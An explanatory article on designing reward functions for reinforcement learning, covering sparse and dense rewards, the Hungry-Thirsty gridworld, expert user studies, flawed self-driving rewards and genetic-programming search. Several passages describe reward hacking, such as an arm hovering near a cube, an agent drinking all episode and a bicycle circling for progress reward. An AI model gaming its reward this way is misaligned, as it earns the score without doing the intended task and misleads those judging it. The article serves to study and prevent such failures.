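# Hand-written and automatically designed reward functions in reinforcement learning

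## What is a reward function, and what would make one good?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error how to act in an environment. After each step the agent receives a number, the reward, and over many attempts it adjusts its behaviour to make the total reward as large as it can. The reward function is the rule that produces these numbers. Engineers use reinforcement learning to train robots, game-playing programs and language models. Each time, somebody has to supply a reward function, because the learning algorithm has no other information about which behaviour people want.

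People usually write reward functions by hand. Researchers have also developed automated methods that evolve reward functions as small programs, learn extra rewards while the agent trains, or use a language model to write the reward as code and revise it after each test. Comparing these methods requires some vocabulary and a clear idea of what makes a reward function good.

### States, actions and return

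At each time step the environment is in some state, such as the position of a robot's joints and of a cube on a table. The agent picks an action, the environment moves to a new state, often with some randomness, and the reward function returns a number. The agent's rule for choosing an action in each state is its policy, and training means improving the policy. What the agent maximises is the discounted return, the sum of all rewards with later ones counting for less:

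G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives in a hundred steps adds about 0.37 to the return. At γ = 0.5, the same reward ten steps away adds less than 0.001.

Because only return counts, a reward function amounts to a ranking of behaviours. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) gives a driving example in which a safe trip has a return of 10, a parked car 0 and a crash −50. These values put the three outcomes in a sensible order, and the fault shows up only in the averages. A driver who completes nine trips in ten and crashes on the tenth averages 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, which is more than the parked car gets. If those were the only two options, an agent trained on these numbers would learn to drive with a one-in-ten risk of crashing. To make parking the better choice, the designer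 would have to set the crash penalty above 90.

Q-learning, a standard algorithm from 1989, learns a policy by way of a table. For every state s and action a the table holds an estimate Q(s, a) of the return to expect, and after each step the agent moves that estimate towards the reward it has just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state s′:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, b)]

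The maximum is taken over all actions b, and the learning rate α sets how far each update moves the estimate. With a small probability ε, the agent acts at random instead of using the table, so that it keeps exploring.

### Sparse and dense rewards

The simplest reward function for most tasks gives 1 on success and 0 otherwise, which is called a sparse reward. A dense reward also gives credit for progress along the way. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a comparison of automatic design methods, describes a task in which a robot arm must lift a cube and hold it at a target height for two seconds. The dense reward for this task adds up separate terms for reaching the cube, lifting it and keeping it in place. A sparse version would reward only the completed hold.

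A sparse reward is arguably the correct one, since the agent can earn it only by doing the task, but the agent may still learn nothing from it. An untrained robot arm moves more or less at random and will almost never hold a cube in the air for two seconds, so nearly every attempt earns 0. In Q-learning, the update then mixes zeros into a table of values that are already near zero. Other methods adjust a neural network by comparing better attempts with worse ones. When all attempts score the same, the gradient, which gives the direction in which to adjust the network, is also zero.

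In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) deliberately produced this failure. They asked a language model with 1.5 billion parameters to find a path through a star-shaped graph with ten branches of ten nodes each, and rewarded only correct answers. The model never found a correct path, and training did not improve it. Two of the remedies they tried reward individual reasoning steps based on how often the model, or a helper model, succeeds from that step on. With no successes, these rewards, which were meant to be dense, were also zero. Stronger helper models produced nonzero rewards, but the model still failed. Mixing in easier graphs with five branches of five nodes worked, although graphs with only two branches or only two nodes per branch did not help.

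A few successes may not be enough either. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a run that trained a 14-billion-parameter model to repair real software bugs. By step 146, only about 5% of its attempts passed any test, and its average reward was 0.181, slightly below the 0.196 at step 16. Training was stable, but the model had gained no new ability to fix bugs.

Whether a sparse reward works depends on what the agent can already do. *π∗0.6* (2025) uses one for a pretrained robot control model: each step gives a reward of −1, success ends the episode with a reward of 0, and failure brings a large penalty. This definition is attractive because it fits essentially any task. A designer can also switch from one kind of reward to the other. *AlphaCNOT* (2026) trains a program to simplify quantum circuits by turning a given matrix into the identity matrix. Rewarding the untrained program only for reaching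 the identity matrix would have given it the same reward every time. The program therefore trained first on a dense reward, based on the number of wrong matrix entries, and then on the sparse one. This did better than the dense reward alone.

A reward function that gives rewards more often is not necessarily better. Molinghen and Lenaerts (2025), in *Zero-Incentive Dynamics*, define reward density as the share of possible state transitions whose reward is above the base rate. On one small map, 3 of 101 transitions met this condition, a density of about 0.03. Removing some of the other transitions raised the density, but a randomly moving agent then reached the exit less often. They argue that the real obstacle is a required step that brings no reward. In a grid game where agents must get past laser beams, rewarding each agent's first crossing of each beam made learning much faster. Delaying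 those rewards by one to four steps eroded the benefit, even though the number of rewards stayed the same.

Dense rewards can lead to reward hacking, in which the agent gets high reward without doing what the designer wanted. Each added term rewards something other than the task itself, and the agent may find a way to collect that reward without completing the task. For example, an arm that gets a small reward for every moment its gripper is near the cube can score well by hovering there.

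### The task metric and the reward design problem

An agent trains on the reward, R, but people judge the trained agent by a separate measure of success, the task metric F. Without such a measure, they couldn't say that the agent had hacked its reward. For the robot arm, F might be the share of evaluation attempts that end in a full two-second hold, so eight successes in ten attempts would give F = 0.8.

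Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, drew this distinction with an analogy from biology. An animal's evolutionary success is measured by how well it reproduces, or its fitness, but the animal learns from rewards that evolution has built into it, such as those for eating, and not from a count of its descendants. Researchers in this tradition still call the task metric "fitness". The reward hypothesis holds that any goal can be expressed as maximising a sum of rewards. Even if that is true, it doesn't tell us how to find the right rewards.

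F has to come from somewhere too. For many tasks a success rate will do, but *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025), which deals with a racing video game, points out that a metric can be as hard to write as a reward when success is vague or too complicated to put into numbers. The formal problem sets this difficulty aside and takes F as given:

R∗ = argmax F(A(R))

R is a reward function from the set of candidates. A is the learning algorithm, including its settings and the environment it runs in, and A(R) is the policy produced by a full training run on R. F scores that policy. The solution R∗ is the candidate whose trained agent gets the highest score. Training and testing both involve chance, so the full statement maximises the expected score, and in practice researchers average over several runs.

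This is the reward design problem, which consists of one search inside another. In the inner search, an agent looks for a policy that earns a lot of reward. In the outer search, a person or a program looks for a reward function whose agents do well on F. The amount of reward an agent collects doesn't affect the outer search. If a candidate reward function gives a very large reward for standing still, its score is still only the value of standing still under F, which is usually zero.

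*Beyond Scripted Search* (2026) notes that F(A(R)) has no analytic form, so the only way to evaluate a candidate reward function is to put it into the environment, train an agent and measure the result. *STRIDE* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) includes the same restriction in its definition of the problem, where the designer can learn about F only by querying it about a finished policy. Reading a candidate's code is a poor substitute. In one round of an automatic search that *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* reproduces, a language model wrote eight reward functions for a robot that has to press a button. All eight passed the check for errors, but after a million training steps each, the resulting agents' success rates ranged from 0% to 89%.

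### Why the best reward can differ from the task metric

An agent can be trained directly on F, so that it receives reward only when it succeeds. This works if the agent has unlimited time and can observe the full state, because Q-learning eventually converges to the best policy for whatever reward it receives, and the best policy for F is the one people want. The argument for using a different reward is that real agents have limited time and ability.

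*Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, a 2010 follow-up by Singh, Lewis and colleagues, showed how large the difference can be. Their agent moves about a 3 × 3 grid of three dead-end corridors, one of which has a worm at its end. When the agent eats the worm, a new one appears in one of the other corridors, and the agent can see a worm only when standing on its square. F counts worms eaten in 10,000 steps. An agent rewarded only for eating averaged 1.1 worms. It planned using a model of the world that ignored where it had already looked, and it got stuck. An agent that moved at random averaged 60.5. The best reward that the search found put a weight of 0.147 on eating and 0.989 on doing things the agent had not done recently, which F does not count. With that reward, the same planner averaged 408.7 worms.

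The advantage depends on how limited the agent is. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) measured this in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* by varying how many steps ahead the agent could plan, from zero to nine. They used the same corridors, but now the agent could see the worm. An agent that cannot plan at all acts at random under any reward, so a better reward did not help. With eight or more steps, the agent could always find a path to the worm, and rewarding it for worms alone was already optimal. In between, a well-chosen reward helped a great deal, in some cases as much as two extra steps of planning. These are tiny worlds with two adjustable weights, so the exact figures will not carry over to a robot, but the reasoning should. A reward unlike F makes up for something the learner lacks, so a better learner needs less help from it. R∗ is also specific to a particular learner and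 environment, since its formula includes A.

### The Hungry-Thirsty gridworld

In 2009, Singh, Lewis and Barto introduced a small world that has become a standard place to study these questions. It is a 6 × 6 grid divided into four rooms by walls with gaps in them. Food is in one corner and water in another, and the corners change from one agent to the next. At each step the agent moves north, south, east or west, eats, or drinks. It can eat only at the food and only when it is not thirsty, and eating relieves hunger for one step. It can drink only at the water. After it drinks, thirst returns with probability 0.1 at each step, which takes ten steps on average. The score, F, is the number of steps on which the agent is not hungry.

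Drinking earns no score, but an agent that never drinks soon cannot eat. The two nearest corners are at least five moves apart, and the agent has a 0.9⁵, or about 59%, chance of making five moves without getting thirsty again. A good agent shuttles between the two corners, eating for as long as it can before going back to drink.

In 2023 Booth, Knox and colleagues, in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, restated the game with episodes of 200 steps and a compact notation. The reward depends only on whether the agent is hungry and whether it is thirsty, so four numbers, written [a, b, c, d], describe the whole reward function:

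| Reward | Hungry | Thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| a | yes | yes |
| b | yes | no |
| c | no | yes |
| d | no | no |

The sparse reward that copies the score is [0, 0, 1, 1]. Under it, a Q-learning agent gets no reward until it happens to drink, cross the grid in time and eat. Even then, only the last move gains value at first, and the agent needs repeated visits before that value spreads back through the table to drinking. Many algorithms do eventually learn the task this way, as Booth and colleagues note, but they usually learn it faster with a reward that takes thirst into account. The best reward that Singh and colleagues found, by exhaustive search in a version without episodes, was [−0.05, −0.01, 1.0, 0.5]. A hungry agent that drinks moves from −0.05 to −0.01, so drinking immediately increases its reward.

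The amount has to be small. The reward [0, 1, 1, 1], for example, gives the agent 1 whenever it is fed, watered or both. The agent can hack this reward by standing at the water and drinking for the whole episode, which earns 1 at almost every step but leaves it with a final score of zero. Experts have made less obvious versions of the same mistake when designing rewards for this game.

The reward design problem also suggests three questions to ask of any method for solving it. The first is how much human effort the method takes, since people have to write F, decide which candidates to consider and, where no machine does it, invent the candidates themselves. The second is how many training runs, and how many steps, the method needs to find a good reward, since each evaluation of F(A(R)) requires a training run. The third is how far people can trust the reward to produce the behaviour they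 had in mind, including with another learner or in another environment, since a high score applies only to the F and A used to compute it.

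## What does writing a reward function by hand cost, and how often does it fail?

A hand-written reward function is usually a weighted sum of terms, one for each thing the designer thinks matters. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, uses the example of the walker, a standard simulated task in which a figure has to learn to walk. Its reward adds a bonus for staying upright and a term for moving forward, and subtracts a penalty for effort. The weights determine how much each term counts when the terms conflict. If the effort penalty is too heavy, the best policy is to stand still.

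The task doesn't specify what the weights should be, so designers look for them by trial and error. Knox's lecture *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems* breaks this process into four steps. The designer drafts a problem, including its reward function, picks a learning algorithm to test it with, and trains an agent. If the agent behaves wrongly, the designer changes the problem, usually the reward, and repeats the process. This loop is the outer search of the reward design problem, carried out by a person.

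### What the loop costs

There is little data on how much human effort goes into writing a reward function by hand. *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) makes the common complaint that the process is "slow, brittle, and dominated by trial-and-error", but does not report how many hours it takes. Almost no records exist of the time spent on a real robot's reward, from first draft to final version.

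A few studies have timed parts of reward design. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), participants tuned four reward weights for a robot arm that had to keep suitable distances from a person's head and torso, a vase and a table. They worked significantly faster, and got better behaviour, when they tuned a separate reward for each environment than when they tuned one reward for all of them. Some of the effort therefore goes into finding weights that work across environments. Muslimani and colleagues also timed 11 practitioners, but they were choosing between finished reward functions, not writing them.

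Reward functions are often short. *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2023) documents ten published driving rewards in full, most with three to five terms. The designer's work is choosing the terms and weights, and much of the waiting is for agents to train. Even in the small Hungry-Thirsty game, Booth and colleagues needed 3.1 to 8.5 minutes on average, depending on the algorithm, to train one agent with a neural network. At that rate, a designer training one agent at a time can see the results of about 7 to 19 attempts an hour.

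### What practitioners say they do

Booth and colleagues surveyed 24 people from company research divisions and universities who had all designed a reward function in the past year. Of these, 22 (92%) had refined their latest one by trial and error. Fifteen said they had started from a reward that someone else had written, and 15 had relied on intuition about how the agent would learn. To judge the result, 18 watched the trained agent and 15 plotted a performance metric.

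At most 20 of the survey's 24 respondents, or 83%, had seen suboptimal behaviour after training, and some of them blamed the algorithm instead of the reward. Papers on automatic reward design often say that 89% of practitioners find their own rewards suboptimal, but that figure is not in the survey. It probably comes from counting ticks as if they were people, since respondents could tick several answers. Seven had seen the agent exploit a loophole, 13 had changed the reward because performance levelled off too low, 11 had changed the algorithm or its settings for the same reason, and four answered no. Of these 35 ticks, 31 (89%) were some form of yes.

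### Thirty experts and a small game

The same team also observed 30 people with training or research experience in reinforcement learning, mostly doctoral students, as each spent an hour with Hungry-Thirsty. Participants chose the four reward values, a learning algorithm and its settings, trained at least three agents, and submitted their best combination. They knew how the game was scored and could see the score plotted during training. The ten best would earn a bonus. The first 12 participants struggled on the 6 × 6 grid, so the researchers gave the other 18 a 4 × 4 version.

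The experts tried 4.1 different reward functions on average. All but one of the experts (97%) shaped the reward, adding guidance beyond the score itself. They didn't need to, because every available algorithm could learn from the sparse reward [0, 0, 1, 1].

Booth and colleagues computed the best policy for each submitted reward directly, so that flaws in a learning agent could not affect the result. They called a reward valid if this policy scored as well as the best policy for the sparse reward. With food and water in neighbouring corners, 25 of the 30 experts' rewards were valid. With food and water as far apart as possible, only 14 (47%) were valid.

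The participants had only an hour and lacked the experience of engineers who work on their own projects for weeks. But the game has only four numbers to set, and the participants could see an exact task metric on the screen, two advantages that designers of robot rewards don't have.

### Why one expert's agent would never eat

Most of the experts (83%) set the four numbers by judging how good each state was. One gave 1 to being fed and watered, as the best state, and −1 to being hungry and thirsty, as the worst. This expert also reasoned that "being ¬T is better than being ¬H", meaning that it is better to be free of thirst than of hunger, and chose [−1.0, 0.3, −0.35, 1.0]. These numbers look sensible as a ranking of single moments, but the agent maximises the sum of its rewards over time.

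In the 4 × 4 grid, food and water are in opposite corners, nine moves apart. An agent that leaves the water has a 39% chance (0.9⁹) of reaching the food without getting thirsty. If it does, it eats until thirst returns, on average at the tenth step, and then walks back to drink.

| Part of the trip | Steps | Reward per step | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walks to the food, hungry but not thirsty | 9 | 0.3 | 2.7 |
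| Eats, not thirsty | 9 | 1.0 | 9.0 |
| Eats once more as thirst returns | 1 | −0.35 | −0.35 |
| Walks back, hungry and thirsty | 9 | −1.0 | −9.0 |
| Drinks | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Total | 29 | | 2.65 |

If the agent stays at the water and drinking keeps its thirst away, it earns 0.3 per step. Over 29 steps that comes to 8.7, more than three times the reward for the lucky trip. In the other 61% of cases, the agent gets thirsty before it reaches the food, and the trip earns even less. Over a full 200-step episode, drinking earns a reward of 60, but the agent's score is zero because it never eats.

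The problem is the second number, 0.3. The expert chose it to mark this state as tolerable, but the agent can collect it 200 times. The best reward that Singh and colleagues found in 2009 gives the same state −0.01. With that reward, the lucky trip earns 4.95 and 29 steps of drinking earn −0.29, so the agent has a reason to leave.

Knowing about this problem does not always prevent it. Only 30% of the experts mentioned that rewards add up or that it matters how often the agent visits a state. One who did said that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty was a mistake, because the agent would accumulate reward at the water. That expert's own reward function, [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1.0], has this flaw and fails when food and water are far apart.

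### Rewards that suit only one learner

A reward can be valid and still disappoint when somebody else uses it. The combination of learning algorithm, settings and environment in which an agent trains is its learning context. Booth and colleagues call a reward function r₁ overfitted to a context A₁ if some other reward r₂ exists for which both of these hold:

F(A₁(r₁)) > F(A₁(r₂))

average of F(A(r₁)) < average of F(A(r₂)), taken over a wider range of contexts A

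The reward function r₁ performs better in the learning contexts where the designer tuned it and worse in others. The idea comes from ordinary machine learning, where a model can fit its training data too closely and then fail on new data. Here the learning contexts take the place of the data.

To see how common this is, the researchers trained Q-learning agents on 5,196 reward functions for Hungry-Thirsty. They drew each function's four values from a set of nine between −1 and 1 and left out some obviously wrong functions. They trained ten agents per reward, or about 52,000 training runs for each group of settings, and ranked the rewards by the score the agents collected during training. Then they changed the discount factor γ or the learning rate α and ranked the rewards again. Neural-network algorithms were too slow to train on this many rewards, so the researchers used 107 rewards the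 experts had written, all valid in the easy layouts, to compare Q-learning with three neural-network methods (PPO, A2C and DDQN).

Their measure of agreement, Kendall's tau, compares how two rankings order each pair of reward functions. It is 1 if the rankings order every pair the same way, −1 if they order every pair oppositely, and 0 if they agree on half the pairs.

| Contexts compared | Reward functions | Kendall's tau |
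|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 |
| γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 |
| γ = 0.8 and γ = 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.12 |
| α = 0.25 and α = 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 |
| PPO and A2C | 107 | 0.25 |
| PPO and Q-learning | 107 | 0.13 |
| A2C and DDQN | 107 | −0.01 |
| PPO and DDQN | 107 | −0.04 |
| DDQN and Q-learning | 107 | −0.06 |
| A2C and Q-learning | 107 | −0.08 |

Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.07 means that the two rankings agree on about 54 of every 100 pairs of rewards. Knowing which of two rewards wins at γ = 0.99 is therefore hardly more useful than a coin toss for predicting which wins at γ = 0.8. Even the rankings for PPO and A2C, the most similar pair of algorithms, agree on only about 63 of every 100 pairs of rewards. With just 107 rewards, this was also the only comparison of algorithms in which the researchers could rule out chance.

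The reward [−0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1.0] averaged 232,055 fed steps over 5,000 training episodes with DDQN and 107 with A2C. The researchers had picked this example because it was extreme, so they ran it 30 more times. DDQN still did far better, but its average fell to between about 95,000 and 183,000. A reward chosen because it scored highest among many is likely to show a similar drop when retested.

A reward can work well across settings even when correlations across thousands of rewards are low. The best reward at γ = 0.99 was [−0.05, −0.05, 0.5, 0.5]. In reruns of 1,000 agents each, it also did at least as well as the original winners at γ = 0.8 and γ = 0.5, but it did clearly worse than the original winner when the learning rate was raised to 0.25. This reward is the task score multiplied by 0.55, minus 0.05 per step. Since every episode lasts 200 steps, that change does not alter which policy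 is best. With PPO and A2C, the sparse reward [0, 0, 1, 1] performed best. In this game, the rewards that transferred best stayed close to the score. That may not hold for tasks in which an agent learns nothing from a sparse reward.

The experts' rewards showed signs of overfitting as well. Booth and colleagues retrained agents on every reward each person had tried, using PPO, A2C and DDQN with fixed settings. They counted a person as overfitting if, with any of the three algorithms, a rejected reward led to at least 20,000 more fed steps over 5,000 episodes than the submitted one, or four more per episode. Of the 22 experts who had tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid in the easy layouts, 15 had overfitted by this measure. One of them had tried [−0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 1], which gave about 28 fed steps per episode with DDQN, and then submitted [−5, 15, 5, 100], which gave 0.2.

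This 68% is a generous count, because a rejected reward only had to beat the submitted one under one of three algorithms. When the researchers averaged over the three algorithms instead, 11 of 24 experts had passed over a clearly better reward. Neither count establishes that the submitted reward was better in the expert's own set-up, which the definition of overfitting requires, so some of these cases may just be bad choices. The experiments with thousands of rewards are stronger evidence that overfitting exists. The user study shows that people who tune a reward for an hour often end up with one that others should not copy.

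Copying rewards is common, however, and causes problems for research. Suppose a team tunes a reward with its new algorithm, then removes one component to test whether it helps. If performance falls, the component may be useful, or the reward may just have been tuned to suit the complete algorithm. Booth and colleagues therefore recommend defining one fixed reward that states the task and another that anyone may tune as a setting of the learning algorithm.

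### Eight checks on driving rewards

Published rewards for serious tasks have faults similar to those in Hungry-Thirsty, a toy problem. Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars and developed eight checks for reward functions. A reward function that fails any of the first five has a flaw, while failing any of the last three is a warning.

| Check | What to look for | Result in the driving papers |
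|---|---|---|
| 1. Unsafe shaping | Rewards for a way of driving, with no guarantee that the best policy stays the same | 13 of 19 used shaping; none of the 8 studied closely discussed a guarantee |
| 2. Wrong order | A higher return for an outcome that everyone agrees is worse | 7 of 9 ranked a crash above staying parked |
| 3. Wrong risk | A higher return for gambles that people would refuse | All 9 accepted more crashes than a drunk teenage driver has |
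| 4. Loopholes | Bad behaviour in trained agents that the reward encourages | No catastrophic cases; one racing car kept to the middle of the track |
| 5. Missing attributes | Outcomes that matter but have no term | All 10 lacked at least one |
| 6. Redundant attributes | Two terms that measure the same outcome | No count |
| 7. Trial and error | Tuning the reward until the agent performs well | All 8 whose authors described their process |
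| 8. Incomplete description | Missing details such as the discount factor or when an episode ends | 9 of 10 |

The second check takes only addition. The 2017 paper that introduced CARLA, a driving simulator, trained a car with five reward terms. The car got 1 for each metre of progress and 0.05 for each km/h of added speed. It lost 0.00002 for total collision damage, and up to 2 each for overlapping the pavement and the opposite lane. Knox and colleagues imagined a one-kilometre route on which the car drives well for 500 metres, reaches 60 km/h, swerves fully into the other lane and crashes. Its return is 500 + 3 − 0.00002 − 2, or about 501. A car that stays parked gets 0. A designer could have done this sum before training and seen that the reward function scores a guaranteed crash far above not driving.

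For the third check the designer has to find the crash rate at which driving and staying put are worth the same. If p is the share of trips that succeed, this happens when

G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

One of the two rewards that passed the second check was for crossing an intersection. It gives −0.01 per step, −10 for a collision and 1 for getting across. With steps of 0.2 seconds and a crossing time of 4 seconds, a successful trip earns 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, and a crash halfway earns −10 − 0.1 = −10.1. A car that waits until the 20-second time limit loses 0.01 a hundred times and ends with −1. Driving and waiting have equal expected returns when the probability of crossing safely is 9.1 ÷ 10.9, or about 0.835, so driving has the higher expected return even if almost one crossing in six ends in a crash. Since a crossing is about 20 metres long and crashes happen halfway, that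 is about one collision every 110 metres.

The other reward that passed the second check was the strictest of the nine. Knox and colleagues estimate that it still favours driving over parking for a car that crashes 2,000 times as often as a drunk 16- or 17-year-old in the United States. All these estimates depend on assumptions about speeds and route lengths, but the gaps are so wide that better assumptions would hardly close them. One of the nine rewards was for a racing game, where real-world safety standards don't apply.

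Designers keep crash penalties low because a beginner crashes all the time, and a high penalty may teach the agent that the safest thing is never to move. Knox and colleagues accept this but argue that a penalty that suits a beginner is too small for a competent driver, so no fixed penalty can be right. They suggest starting with a better policy, or with a low penalty that rises to its true value as the agent improves.

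Shaping causes less obvious problems. One of the papers used a penalty for changing lanes, which encourages steady driving most of the time but also discourages a car from moving away from an erratic pedestrian. Other loopholes are easy to see. A simulated bicycle, for example, once rode in circles to collect the same progress reward repeatedly. Knox and colleagues found nothing so blatant in the driving papers and suggest that trial and error had already removed such cases. If so, trial and error is good at catching failures that a person can see in a video but poor at catching a reward function that penalizes crashes too lightly.

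### What speaks for writing it by hand

The driving rewards could be checked because people can read hand-written rewards, which is one of their strengths. Each term has a name, a unit and a weight, so a reviewer can work out the return of a crash on paper. A neural network that outputs rewards can't be checked this way. A designer can also make the return easy to interpret. In the lecture's example, the agent gets −1 per step until it reaches a goal, so the return is minus the time taken, and maximising it means arriving as soon as possible. If the agent instead gets 1 for every step towards the goal and 0 otherwise, the return counts steps in the right direction, and the agent can raise it by going back and forth.

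Expert knowledge also helps a lot when success is rare. Lee and colleagues trained agents on 12 robot-arm tasks with the rewards that came with the benchmark. The agents succeeded in 17% of attempts with sparse rewards and 74% with hand-written dense ones. On four harder tasks for a humanoid robot, agents trained with hand-written rewards succeeded only about 5% of the time. Rewards from language models did better on both sets, but part of the gap may come from tuning, because those rewards were found by a search that used the same learning algorithm as the final test, while the benchmark's rewards were ready-made.

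Writing a reward by hand takes few training runs and no search software. In a study by Booth and colleagues, people settled on a reward after about four attempts, and 14 of the 30 chose one that was valid everywhere. A person can also notice that the metric itself is wrong. Knox and colleagues accept trial and error when watching an agent changes the designer's mind about what good performance is. They also accept it for tuning a separate shaping reward, as long as the statement of the task stays fixed.

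## How do evolution and genetic programming find a reward function?

The simplest way to automate the search for a reward function is to test every candidate. Singh and colleagues did this for Hungry-Thirsty in 2009. They limited each of the four reward values to a set of levels between −1 and 1, which gave 3,240 reward functions. For each one, they ran Q-learning agents for 75,000 steps each and averaged the agents' scores. They repeated this with several combinations of the learning rate α and the exploration rate ε and kept each reward function's best average, so that none ranked low just because one setting did not suit it.

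The best reward was the one already described, [−0.05, −0.01, 1.0, 0.5]. Sparse rewards that copied the score did very poorly. Singh and colleagues suspect this is because these rewards are never negative. The agent's Q-table starts near zero, so if every hungry step gives a small negative reward, the actions it has tried soon look worse than the ones it hasn't, and it explores. Rewards that depended only on hunger but could be negative did better, and many rewards that also depended on thirst did better still.

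The size of the thirst penalty mattered a great deal. Under the winning reward, thirst lowers a hungry agent's reward by 0.04 per step. For each penalty size, Singh and colleagues found the best score reached by any reward with that penalty. Every reward that beat the best hunger-only reward had a positive thirst penalty, but the scores peaked at 0.04 and only penalties close to that value helped. Some other rewards kept agents free of thirst far more of the time, but those agents did not eat often enough. A designer might well guess that thirst should be penalized but would be unlikely to guess the right amount.

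A second experiment used the same grid with two boxes in place of the food and water. A closed box contained food, which escaped unless the agent opened the box and ate on the next step, while the box was half open. In one version, the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000 of 20,000 steps. The best of 54,000 reward functions gave a hungry agent −0.01 when one box was half open and −0.05 most of the rest of the time. The agent therefore learned to open boxes while they were empty, and it began eating at full speed as soon as food appeared. An agent rewarded only for eating had to start learning when the food appeared.

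Testing every possible reward function is practical only for very small problems. If each of the four entries in the Hungry-Thirsty reward can take nine values, there are 9⁴ = 6,561 possible rewards. Adding one more yes-or-no input doubles the number of entries to eight and raises the number of rewards to about 43 million. If the reward can also depend on which of the 36 squares the agent occupies, it has 144 entries and there are about 10¹³⁷ possible rewards. Even the original search requires 243 million steps if each reward is tested for a single lifetime. Singh and colleagues chose exhaustive search because they wanted to study what good rewards look like, and they expected later work to use more efficient search methods.

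### Evolution as a search method

An evolutionary search tests a small population of candidates, discards the worst, and makes new candidates by altering and combining the best. *Learning to Win, Lose and Cooperate through Reward Signal Evolution* (Muszyński, Hofmann and Wang, 2021) describes an early application to rewards. In 1991, David Ackley and Michael Littman gave simulated creatures two inherited neural networks. One produced the creature's reward and stayed fixed for life. The other chose the creature's actions and learned from that reward. Mutations changed the reward from one generation to the next, so evolution could improve it.

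In 2008 Eiji Uchibe and Kenji Doya evolved extra rewards for agents that also had a task reward. Their learning algorithm was designed to keep the extra rewards from changing the agents' final behaviour. In *Co-evolution of shaping rewards and meta-parameters in reinforcement learning*, Elfwing, Uchibe and Doya evolved shaping rewards together with the learning algorithm's settings. This use of evolution is cautious because the task reward still determines which behaviour is best. Niekum (2010) wanted more freedom. In *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, he used genetic programming to search for rewards that could replace the task reward and set an easier problem whose solution also does well on the original task.

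### How genetic programming works

In genetic programming, each candidate is a small computer program. For reward design, the program takes in facts about the current state and returns a number, the reward. It is usually stored as a tree. The tree for 1 − H, for example, has the minus sign at the top and two branches that end in the constant 1 and the variable H.

The designer first chooses the primitives, the parts from which the search can build programs. *Evolutionary Algorithms in Reinforcement Learning* (Gulčíková, 2025), a master's thesis from Brno, describes a typical set for CartPole, a task in which an agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced on top of it. The variables are the cart's position x and velocity v, and the pole's angle θ and angular velocity ω. The search can also use random constants, the four arithmetic operations, powers and a change of sign. To avoid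 division by zero, the division operator adds a small number to the absolute value of the denominator.

The search then goes through these steps:

1. It generates a population of random trees, some with every branch grown to full depth and others more irregular.
2. It trains an agent with each program as its reward function and measures how well the agent does. This score is the program's fitness.
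3. It selects parents, often by tournament: it draws a few programs at random and takes the fittest of them.
4. It applies crossover, which swaps a branch of one parent with a branch of another.
5. It applies mutation, which replaces a randomly chosen branch with a new random one.
6. It trains agents on the new programs and repeats the process until the training budget runs out.

Many searches also copy the best few programs unchanged into the next generation, so that crossover cannot destroy them. It is also common to limit the depth of the trees, because evolved programs tend to accumulate useless code. Gulčíková set the limit at 17 levels.

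Step 2 takes nearly all the time, because each program needs its own training run.

The choice of fitness is still up to people. Gulčíková wanted agents that learn quickly and then keep what they have learned, so the fitness of a program f adds up the rewards over a short training run and subtracts two penalties:

fitness(f) = ΣRₜ − λ₁ × (how far f strays outside the range 0 to 1) − λ₂ × (1 if f is nearly constant, otherwise 0)

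The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the size of the penalties. The second penalty removes programs that return the same number in every state and so give the agent no guidance.

### One generation on Hungry-Thirsty

An example with invented scores shows how these steps can produce a good reward. H is 1 when the agent is hungry and 0 otherwise, and T is the same for thirst. Programs may combine H, T and constants using addition, subtraction and multiplication. The population has four programs, and each program's score is the number of time steps when the agent is not hungry, out of a lifetime of 75,000.

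| Generation | Program | Reward [a, b, c, d] | Invented score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A: (1 − H) − 0.3 | [−0.3, −0.3, 0.7, 0.7] | 3,000 |
| 1 | B: 0 − (0.04 × T) | [−0.04, 0, −0.04, 0] | 12 |
| 1 | C: H + T | [2, 1, 1, 0] | 2 |
| 1 | D: 0.5 | [0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5] | 5 |
| 2 | A, copied unchanged | [−0.3, −0.3, 0.7, 0.7] | 3,000 |
| 2 | E: (1 − H) − (0.04 × T) | [−0.04, 0, 0.96, 1] | 4,500 |
| 2 | F: 0 − 0.3 | [−0.3, −0.3, −0.3, −0.3] | 20 |
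| 2 | G: (1 − T) − 0.3 | [−0.3, 0.7, −0.3, 0.7] | 10 |

In the first generation, only A is a good reward function. B makes the agent stay at the water, C rewards it for being hungry and thirsty, and D gives it no reason to prefer one action to another. The search then holds two tournaments of two programs each, in which A beats D and B beats C.

Crossover swaps the constant 0.3 in A with the branch 0.04 × T in B. This produces E, which rewards eating and has the thirst penalty of 0.04 that worked best in the exhaustive search. It also produces F, which is useless because it gives the same reward in every state. Mutation then replaces the H in a copy of A with a T. The result, G, rewards the agent for every step without thirst, so the agent keeps drinking and rarely eats.

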